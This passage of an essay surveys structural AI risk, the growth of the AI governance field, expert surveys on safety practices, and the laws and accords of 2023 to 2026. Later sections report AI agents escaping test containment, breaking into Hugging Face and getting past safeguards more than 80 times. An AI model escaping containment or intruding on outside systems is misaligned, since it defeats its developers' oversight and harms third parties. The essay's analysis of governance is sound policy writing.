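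The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks the process is unlikely to run so smoothly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that in this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise, fight and sometimes reverse course, and that the mere expectation of advanced AI may set off conflict well before the AI arrives. The criticism is partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do extrapolate from present incentives. But they also ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, and Christiano and Critch both include resistance in their stories and have competition between countries defeat it. The disagreement is then about whether opposition can win in several rival countries at once. Jedlička's historical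 examples support only the weaker claim that societies shape their technologies.

### Is structural risk a separate kind of risk?

The most common complaint about the term "structural risk" is that its boundaries are unclear. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accept the main point but treat structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk. On this reading, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, or how much changing them would reduce it. They also note that the Uber crash was partly an ordinary accident, since the engineers showed some incompetence. In a later comment, Clarke went further and called much of the terminology unnecessary. In his view, it is enough to keep in mind that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives,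 often all three together.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and later a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, took the opposite view. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He objects that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable when the developers should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are willing to accept some risk to everyone for a large gain of their own.

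The replies to Krueger's post were mostly critical. Steven Byrnes argued that when newcomers hear that AI might kill people, they assume somebody would have ordered it to, so researchers need a word for the case where nobody wanted it. Rohin Shah observed that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point about rhetoric, but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful. Byrnes agreed that a war in which AGIs on both sides wiped out humanity in the crossfire would be neither an accident nor misuse.

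Much of the dispute was about the connotations of the word "accident". A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post noted that lawyers already distinguish intent, recklessness, negligence and accident. Recklessness covers most of what Krueger describes without any theory of structure. But these legal categories describe one party's fault, and don't answer Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question of whether the next party in the same position would do the same.

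*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a sharper definition of structural risks: harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. By that test the Uber crash is not a structural harm, because one engineer would have prevented it by leaving the brake on. The structural claim about Uber concerns how often such crashes happen among companies under the same pressure, and a single crash is poor evidence of that. In the example of the two developers, the structural part is the 25% that remains after one of them reforms.

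In March 2026, Stein's *How are AI agents used?* described structural risks from agents as "mostly theoretical" and said they "have not yet materialised". One such risk is that many agents acting alike might flood emergency phone lines or withdraw deposits all at once. The remark is background to a survey of 177,436 publicly available tools that let AI agents read from or act on outside systems, and counting tools could not reveal such harms. It also concerns only AI's effect on structure, and the claim that competition puts pressure on developers has its own evidence. Still, the remark counts against treating the longer scenarios as established. A theory in which everything looks prosperous until late in the process is hard to refute, so its defenders ought to name early signs. Kulveit and colleagues offer one candidate, a fall in labour's share of income, which should happen well before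 people lose political influence. Stein found that tools for taking action, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, but most of that activity was software work.

Shah and colleagues count structural risk as one of four areas, with misuse, misalignment and honest mistakes by AI systems, but they concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They reason that each structural risk tends to need its own approach, and that a developer can do little about risks that call for new norms or institutions. They still see a role for technical work, since a regulator can require a model to follow a loosely worded standard only if engineers know how to train it to do so. But they call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and say that preventing a race to the bottom requires wide agreement on standards. Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind,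 co-wrote the paper. In 2019 he and Zwetsloot had written that international norms would require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance and political means of punishing breaches. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rival states had managed this before, at least for a while.

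## How did AI governance become a field, and what do its experts recommend?

Dafoe had been calling for research on such norms and institutions since at least 2017, when he was an assistant professor of political science at Yale and a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. At a Boston conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, he argued that AI would probably outperform people in strategically important domains within several decades. He thought this could destabilise world politics and that "AI grand strategy" needed urgent study.

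A group at the Oxford institute took up the work as the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said it had almost a dozen people. Its founding text is Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda he first drafted in July 2017 and released as version 1.0 in August 2018. In the abstract of *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk for CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, he divided the work into three parts. Some researchers would study the technology and its likely consequences, including the costs that fall on outsiders. Others would study politics, including who the relevant actors are, what they want, and how they might avoid an arms race. Governance itself would involve using both to work out which global arrangements are possible and worth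 pursuing.

In slides for a machine-learning audience, also titled *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" to make the development and use of advanced AI as beneficial as possible. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) used "governance" descriptively for whatever processes people use to make and carry out decisions, and normatively for a good set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones.

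AI governance covers a wide range of problems, and one early reader doubted that it was a single subject. The reader questioned what studying a secret project to build superintelligence would teach anyone about protecting equality in an economy full of ordinary AI. People in the field replied that nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing, so it was too soon to specialise. That was probably fair at the time. GovAI (2018) described the field as "in its infancy" in its annual report, and its few funders included the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute.

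### Three pictures of advanced AI

In 2020 Dafoe wrote that the way such research could help depends on what one expects advanced AI to look like, and he distinguished three views.

In the superintelligence picture, which comes from Bostrom's book, one or a few agents are far more capable than any person. Dafoe considers this picture most useful if takeoff is fast. In that case the priority is to help the few groups most likely to build the system acquire a good safety culture, expertise and infrastructure, and to keep them from racing one another. Later somebody has to settle who controls the system and who shares in what it produces, which Dafoe compares to writing a constitution.

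In the ecology picture there are many AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Hanson has imagined an economy of machine minds that has displaced biological humans without any single takeover. Eric Drexler, who works on the future of technology, expects many superhuman but narrow services, which he thinks would be easier to build safely than one general agent. A policy aimed at the leading developer would do much less in such a world, because no single developer would decide the outcome.

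The third picture treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power, electricity or the computer. In this picture, even mundane AI could lower labour's share of income, make surveillance and repression easier, concentrate markets and undermine nuclear stability. Dafoe says most economists and policy analysts see AI this way. Institutions for dealing with these problems mostly exist already, in competition policy, international tax law and controls on trade and investment, but he warns that existing institutions are often badly suited to managing disruption.

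The early surveys' verdicts are fairly sound on the superintelligence picture. Their low opinion of integration is harder to defend on the other two pictures, where Dafoe expects existing social systems to shape the outcome and offer ways to improve it. He notes that the three pictures are compatible and does not choose between them. Even someone who fears only superintelligence has reason to care about the state of the world when it arrives, much as a policy against smoking may prevent more cancer deaths than a new chemotherapy.

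Dafoe also thinks that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research comes from training people, building networks, and giving thoughtful researchers the standing to be heard when a decision comes, rather than from answering particular questions. In technical safety, he thinks the research itself accounts for more of the value, though still less than half. His example is the failed attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. No plan written decades earlier could have foreseen the bargaining between Washington and Moscow, but the most serious proposal still depended on having people like Oppenheimer at hand. The argument is reasonable, but the 80% is one founder's guess, and it is hard for outsiders to evaluate a field whose main product is supposed to be its own growth.

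In an August 2020 survey, researchers disagreed widely about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Of 135 people invited from organisations working on AI safety and governance, 75 replied. The survey asked them to assume that AI had caused such a catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other scenarios" category. The five were a hostile superintelligence that quickly takes over, each of the two parts of Christiano's account of failure, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other scenarios". But every one of the five received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two of them. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

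The median respondent put 50% in total on the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. So these researchers saw about half the danger in scenarios where solving alignment might not help much, such as war and misuse. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario, though some may have done so only because they came to think a different catastrophe would happen first. Respondents were not asked which remedies they preferred.

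### Policy in the technical literature of 2018

Researchers on AGI safety were giving policy little space when Dafoe published his agenda. Everitt, Lea and Hutter updated Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey in their 2018 *AGI Safety Literature Review*, and gave policy one of seven sections and about one page in eight. They also compared six published research agendas and judged only the Future of Life Institute's broad enough to cover the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI.

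Everitt and colleagues write that one could say public policy on AGI "does not exist". Government policies on AI in general consisted mostly of grants, tax concessions and early consultations on ethics and law. The European Union and its industry partners had committed over €3 billion to research and development in AI and robotics, but the EU had not yet drafted an overall policy framework. In the United States, the Trump administration had dropped its predecessor's move towards a federal framework and was concentrating on military AI and cybersecurity.

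Some writers wanted a global regulator, while others wanted governments to fund safety research and otherwise not intervene. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, feared that rules imposed from outside would lead AI researchers to look for ways around them, and he recommended promoting social norms that make developers want to build safe systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy had raised the same fear. Their survey had treated societal proposals as one of three main categories, so policy had, if anything, become less prominent in the technical literature by 2018. Governance developed alongside that literature, led by political scientists.

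### What the surveys of recommended practices found

By 2023 the field had enough specialists for GovAI to survey them. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every statement had a positive average, the overall mean was 1.39, and a majority agreed with 49 of the 50. Seven practices had 98% agreement, including risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party model audits, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

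Such uniform approval is not very impressive. The median respondent took 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds a statement, and the statements were abstract. Schuett and colleagues say that more specific wording would probably have lowered agreement, though they regard the abstraction as useful for a first list. They also acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew.

The least popular practice was telling other AI companies before deploying a powerful model (0.4), followed by not deploying models far more capable than any existing one (0.6). People who worked at AI companies agreed with the list as a whole more than academics did (1.54 against 1.16). But they were less supportive of pausing development when tests find dangerous capabilities (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else) and of notifying the government before deployment (0.5, against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil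 society). With 25 people from companies and 13 from each of the other two groups, neither of these two gaps is statistically significant. Both are in the expected direction, though, since the companies would have to pause or report.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, approached a wider circle of 303 people, including specialists in critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. Seventy-six replied. For each of 27 measures they said whether it would effectively reduce four kinds of risk named in the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures that would work best together. Eight did well on both counts:

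| Measure | Share agreeing that it works, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting of safety incidents and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside checks on how companies run their tests | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors | 59–79% |
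| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents put third-party audits among their ten choices. This is the closest these surveys come to ranking institutional measures against technical ones, and the institutional ones did well. Of the final eight measures, only filtering acts directly on a model's inputs or outputs. The original list of 27 also included training models to be harmless, making them robust to attack, and removing dangerous knowledge from them, but none of these made the final eight.

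However, Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to judge every measure as if the law demanded it, companies carried it out properly and a capable authority enforced it. That premise sets aside most of the doubts about regulation that Sotala and Yampolskiy had collected, such as those over lobbying and slow legislation. It is a sensible way to compare the measures, but it doesn't show how well any of them would work in practice. People from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who replied.

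The two surveys are also not independent of each other. Noemi Dreksler worked on both, and Uuk and colleagues list work by Schuett and colleagues among the sources for more than half of the 27 measures. Respondents in 2024 were partly judging measures that specialists had already approved in 2023.

Neither survey asked experts to choose between governance and alignment research, so neither shows that they rank governance higher. Respondents in 2023 agreed that companies should use the best available safety and alignment techniques (an average of 1.7), have a significant share of staff work on safety (1.7), and undergo third-party audits (1.8). The 2024 survey concerns models already on the market and does not list loss of control to an AGI among its four risks, so its ranking cannot be applied to the long term, which the early surveys covered.

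Opinion outside the field may differ. A later survey of AI experts found that many had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be the ones who learn the arguments. Either way, a poll of specialists overstates how widely AI researchers share these views.

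The invitation lists also give a rough idea of the field's size. In 2020, organisers could name 135 researchers in safety and governance together, and Schuett and colleagues thought the 92 people they invited included a large number of the leading experts "in this relatively small field". Because these lists are of prominent people and mix governance with technical work, they give a lower bound on the two combined.

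### From review boards to audits

Third-party audits and pre-deployment tests serve much the same purpose as the review boards Yampolskiy had proposed for AGI research. Those boards would first have had to decide whether a project counted as AGI research, without an agreed line between narrow AI and AGI.

Uuk and colleagues describe a third-party audit as an outside judgement of a particular model's safety before its release. A government or independent body carries it out, with enough technical access to partly retrain the model and test what it can then do. A pre-deployment risk assessment considers foreseeable misuse and tests for dangerous capabilities, taking into account improvements that might be made to the model later. Both are based on how an existing system behaves, whereas a board in 2012 could only have judged a research plan.

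The drawback of audits is that they happen after a developer has built and paid for a model, whereas a board could stop a project before it began. Risk assessment before training, based on a forecast of what the new model will be able to do, is closest to the old boards in timing. It averaged 1.6 among the experts surveyed in 2023, but Schuett and colleagues could find no public information about any company doing it.

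Who can impose a ban has changed too. Yampolskiy's boards, and the expert body in the treaty plan that Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed, could lead to a ban based on expert concern. The closest current equivalent is a limit set by a third party, such as a regulator, at which a company must immediately halt development and deployment. The trigger is now a test result or a level of risk fixed beforehand. The treaty plan also included oversight of scientific publications. The current counterpart is a company's own review of possible harms before it publishes research, which 98% of respondents supported in 2023. Two of them also suggested that companies should have some kind of internal review board, which would apply Yampolskiy's idea within the firm.

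The likeness is in function, with little sign of direct descent. Every source that Uuk and colleagues list for their measures dates from 2023 or 2024, and many are documents from AI companies and governments. Schuett and colleagues drew their statements from companies' existing or planned practices, proposals in the literature, and talks with colleagues. The expected route into law used to begin with an expert alarm to which states had to respond. In the simple model that Schuett and colleagues describe, companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators write them into law. That route is easier to start, but it lets companies write the first draft of the rules.

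Treaty verification has changed more than auditing. Shulman had suggested that machine inspectors could have unlimited access to state secrets if they were able to report only violations, and that narrow AI could search wiretaps for signs of forbidden projects. Newer proposals rely on much simpler inspection. Under the pre-registration measure in both surveys, a developer would notify a state body before a training run above a certain size. The report could describe the model's design, data and objectives, the computing power used, and the plans for managing risk. Officials can read such a report without advanced AI, and they can set a threshold based on computing power, which earlier writers lacked. Under the AI Act, for instance, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

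Shulman's machine inspector still has one advantage over human auditors, who need deep access to a model to judge it. The more they see, the more they could leak, and his machine was meant to avoid that. A registry also covers only those who register, so it would not expose a government hiding a programme. Dafoe has since argued that technical advances in verification could make global coordination easier, which suggests that he did not consider the problem solved in 2020. The experts surveyed in 2023 were lukewarm even about the modest step of pre-registration. It averaged 1.1, the lowest of any statement about development, and Schuett and colleagues guessed that respondents were unsure which state body should receive the reports.

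## How much did governments and companies adopt after 2022?

When Sotala and Yampolskiy published their survey, it would have been odd to ask which state body should receive reports of large training runs. They thought governments were unlikely to regulate AGI in the near future. Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, and Joel Pitt, whom they cite, did not expect governments to regulate AGI over speculative long-term risks, because its economic benefits were obvious and it might spread through many industries at once. Goertzel and Pitt thought an "AGI Sputnik" might first have to convince the public and policymakers that AGI was possible.

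### Was ChatGPT the Sputnik?

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of 2023, the US president had signed an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries had signed a joint declaration about it, and European Union negotiators had agreed on duties for the makers of the most capable models. The timing fits Goertzel and Pitt's idea well, but it is harder to say how much of this ChatGPT caused. The European Commission had already proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and researchers' open letters in the spring of 2023 added to the alarm.

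Sputnik itself is also an awkward precedent for restraint. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, the United States founded NASA within a year and spent heavily to catch up, but the treaty banning nuclear weapons from orbit came only in 1967. ChatGPT similarly prompted rival companies to rush out their own chatbots and ministers to attend summits. Diplomacy has been as slow as Goertzel and Pitt feared. Four years after ChatGPT's release, no treaty restrains AI development, and the two leading AI powers have only agreed to talk.

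A later event did more to set off enforcement. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigations, a lawsuit and questions from EU officials followed within four months. The hack showed people that a leading developer had failed to contain its own system. Goertzel and Pitt had in mind only events like ChatGPT's release, which showed people what AI could do.

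### The measures of 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China and the EU were among those that signed its declaration, which acknowledges that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration is not binding and provides for no inspection. The summit's more lasting product was the AI safety institute, a state body whose technical staff test advanced models. Britain and the United States each announced one around the time of the summit, and other countries followed. The institutes work by agreement with developers and cannot compel a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

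President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had more force. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. This resembled the pre-registration that experts surveyed by GovAI had shown little enthusiasm for a few months earlier. The department proposed a detailed rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

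### Binding duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act has lasted longer because it is legislation. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), its duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, including openly licensed ones, must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have done.

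For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

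The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received requests, some of them Chinese. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* a change from very cooperative supervision to an approach that expects providers to have done their preparation. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

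On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the reasons that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave journalists in Lisbon. The companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations are possible later.

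The companies may have a legal defence, because some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as replying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, a developer's duties under the Act begin when its containment fails. That would help the regulator punish the developer afterwards, but give it little say over how the developer builds the test environment. No court has ruled on the question.

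### The American states

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was stricter than what followed. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and undergo yearly outside audits. The attorney general could have sued violators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a test based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

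A year later he signed a narrower bill from Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the law. Acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed, so SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and requires disclosure to produce evidence for later laws. State bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

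SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI incident in the summer of 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), though the law was meant to bring such events to light. Wiener considers the omission a mistake. The incident appears to have fallen outside the law because a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intruders at Hugging Face took data.

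Two more California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. The two ideas depend on each other, because certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient, and a company with an easily obtained certificate would be harder to sue.

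New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as measures built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, which Yampolskiy's review boards might have required.

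The terms of the main measures differ a great deal:

| Measure | Binding? | Whom it covers | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody | Nothing |
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes | Developers training above 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | Revoked before the department had a final rule |
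| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | AI Office | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; limits on market access |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Office of Emergency Services takes reports; attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
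| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Large frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Six companies | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No legal consequence |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | No | Two governments | Nobody | Nothing |

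### Washington and Beijing

The federal government has passed no comparable law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what he calls super intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Trump had executives promise to "self-police", which he considers the best balance between progress and safety.

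Congress has had stronger proposals. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general asked Congress that month to regulate large models. States have also had to defend their own power to regulate AI. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports three federal attempts to stop them, all of which California Attorney General Rob Bonta opposed.

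Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. An agent breaking into a hospital network and the theft of a model might both count as incidents, or neither might. Before the next summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

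The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That would be a substantial commitment if it had a written text and a way to verify it, but Bessent's remark to a television channel included neither. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

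### Company frameworks and the pledge to pause

Meanwhile, companies had begun to write rules for themselves. In a frontier safety framework, a developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and sets out the safeguards it must have before continuing to develop or deploy the model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

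On paper, a company's framework commits it to the halt at a fixed limit that experts favored in the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, but no third party sets the limit. The company writes the rule, runs the test, reads the result and can rewrite the rule. A framework can still change what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter security and stronger filters against weapons-related requests, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed one of its thresholds. The precaution was a burden, but Anthropic could take it without giving up the release.

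Stopping would be a far greater sacrifice, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Semafor reported that month, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace and might leave the world less safe than continuing. It replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

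Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage, which is when a rival is close, so an exception for close races removes most of the promise's value. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic was probably right that its pause alone would have achieved little, and the critics were right that outsiders had relied on a commitment that the company could withdraw.

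The new clause in Anthropic's policy also states as a rule something close to the behavior in the 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a leader drops precautions as the runner-up closes in. The model's remedy would be a rule that binds rivals as well, and state law falls short of that. SB 53 penalizes developers for violating their own frameworks, but it lets them revise those frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

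### How the survey's doubts have fared

Sotala and Yampolskiy expected interest groups to bend any regulation, and in California they largely did. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, giving up safety and liability provisions. But the state still sued OpenAI, even though AI investment had helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Voters may push against the industry too. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites surveys suggesting that worries about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both houses of Congress in November.

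The fear of arms races has proved the best founded. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for its retreat. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on technology exports to China, which threatened countermeasures. The survey also reported Carl Shulman's more hopeful argument that such a destabilising technology might make leaders cooperate more than usual. The September agreement is modest evidence for this, since the two rivals reached it during a trade dispute. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

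The doubts about verification have proved only partly right. Several writers in the survey thought that AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, though Sotala and Yampolskiy expected the investments to be large enough to detect. The most capable models have in fact needed enormous computing power, which few companies can afford, so the AI Office knew which companies to write to. The difficulty now is finding out what happens inside them. According to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to California's investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of those incidents public. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, European campaigners object that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.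 They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Verification between states remains untried because no treaty exists yet.

Law has lagged behind the technology, as the survey predicted. SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when an incident occurred that its drafters had not provided for, and the first audits in Illinois are more than a year away. The survey also predicted that rules on the uses of AI would not reach research. This was partly wrong, because the European and state laws apply to models themselves, whatever people use them for. The gap in coverage has narrowed to the period before release, when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

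California used older laws to act on conduct that SB 53 had missed. Bonta's suit of 16 November rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that covers interference with rights a whole community shares. Neither mentions AI, and the penalties were not designed for companies of this size. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The court could count many more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which could matter far more.

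### What changed in developers' conduct

The clearest evidence of a government body getting a model changed comes from the safety institutes, which have the least legal power of these bodies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The fix was easy and in OpenAI's interest, and the account is OpenAI's own. It shows that testers with access can improve a product, but not what happens when their findings would delay a launch.

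The AI Act has made companies produce information. They have signed the code, filed incident reports and answered the first round of questions. The Commission has most recently asked how many incidents took place, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices in response. The answers may supply the missing evidence. By late November, the Commission had only made requests, and campaigners were still urging it to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

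OpenAI changed its conduct most visibly after the July incident. In August it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, and it later paused training when another agent got past its safeguards. It made the promises before Bonta announced his investigation, and took all of these steps before California sued. The incident and its publicity more likely prompted the changes than any particular law did, though fear of lawsuits may have played a part. A court could still require more. California wants an order for better monitoring and secure test environments, according to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it.

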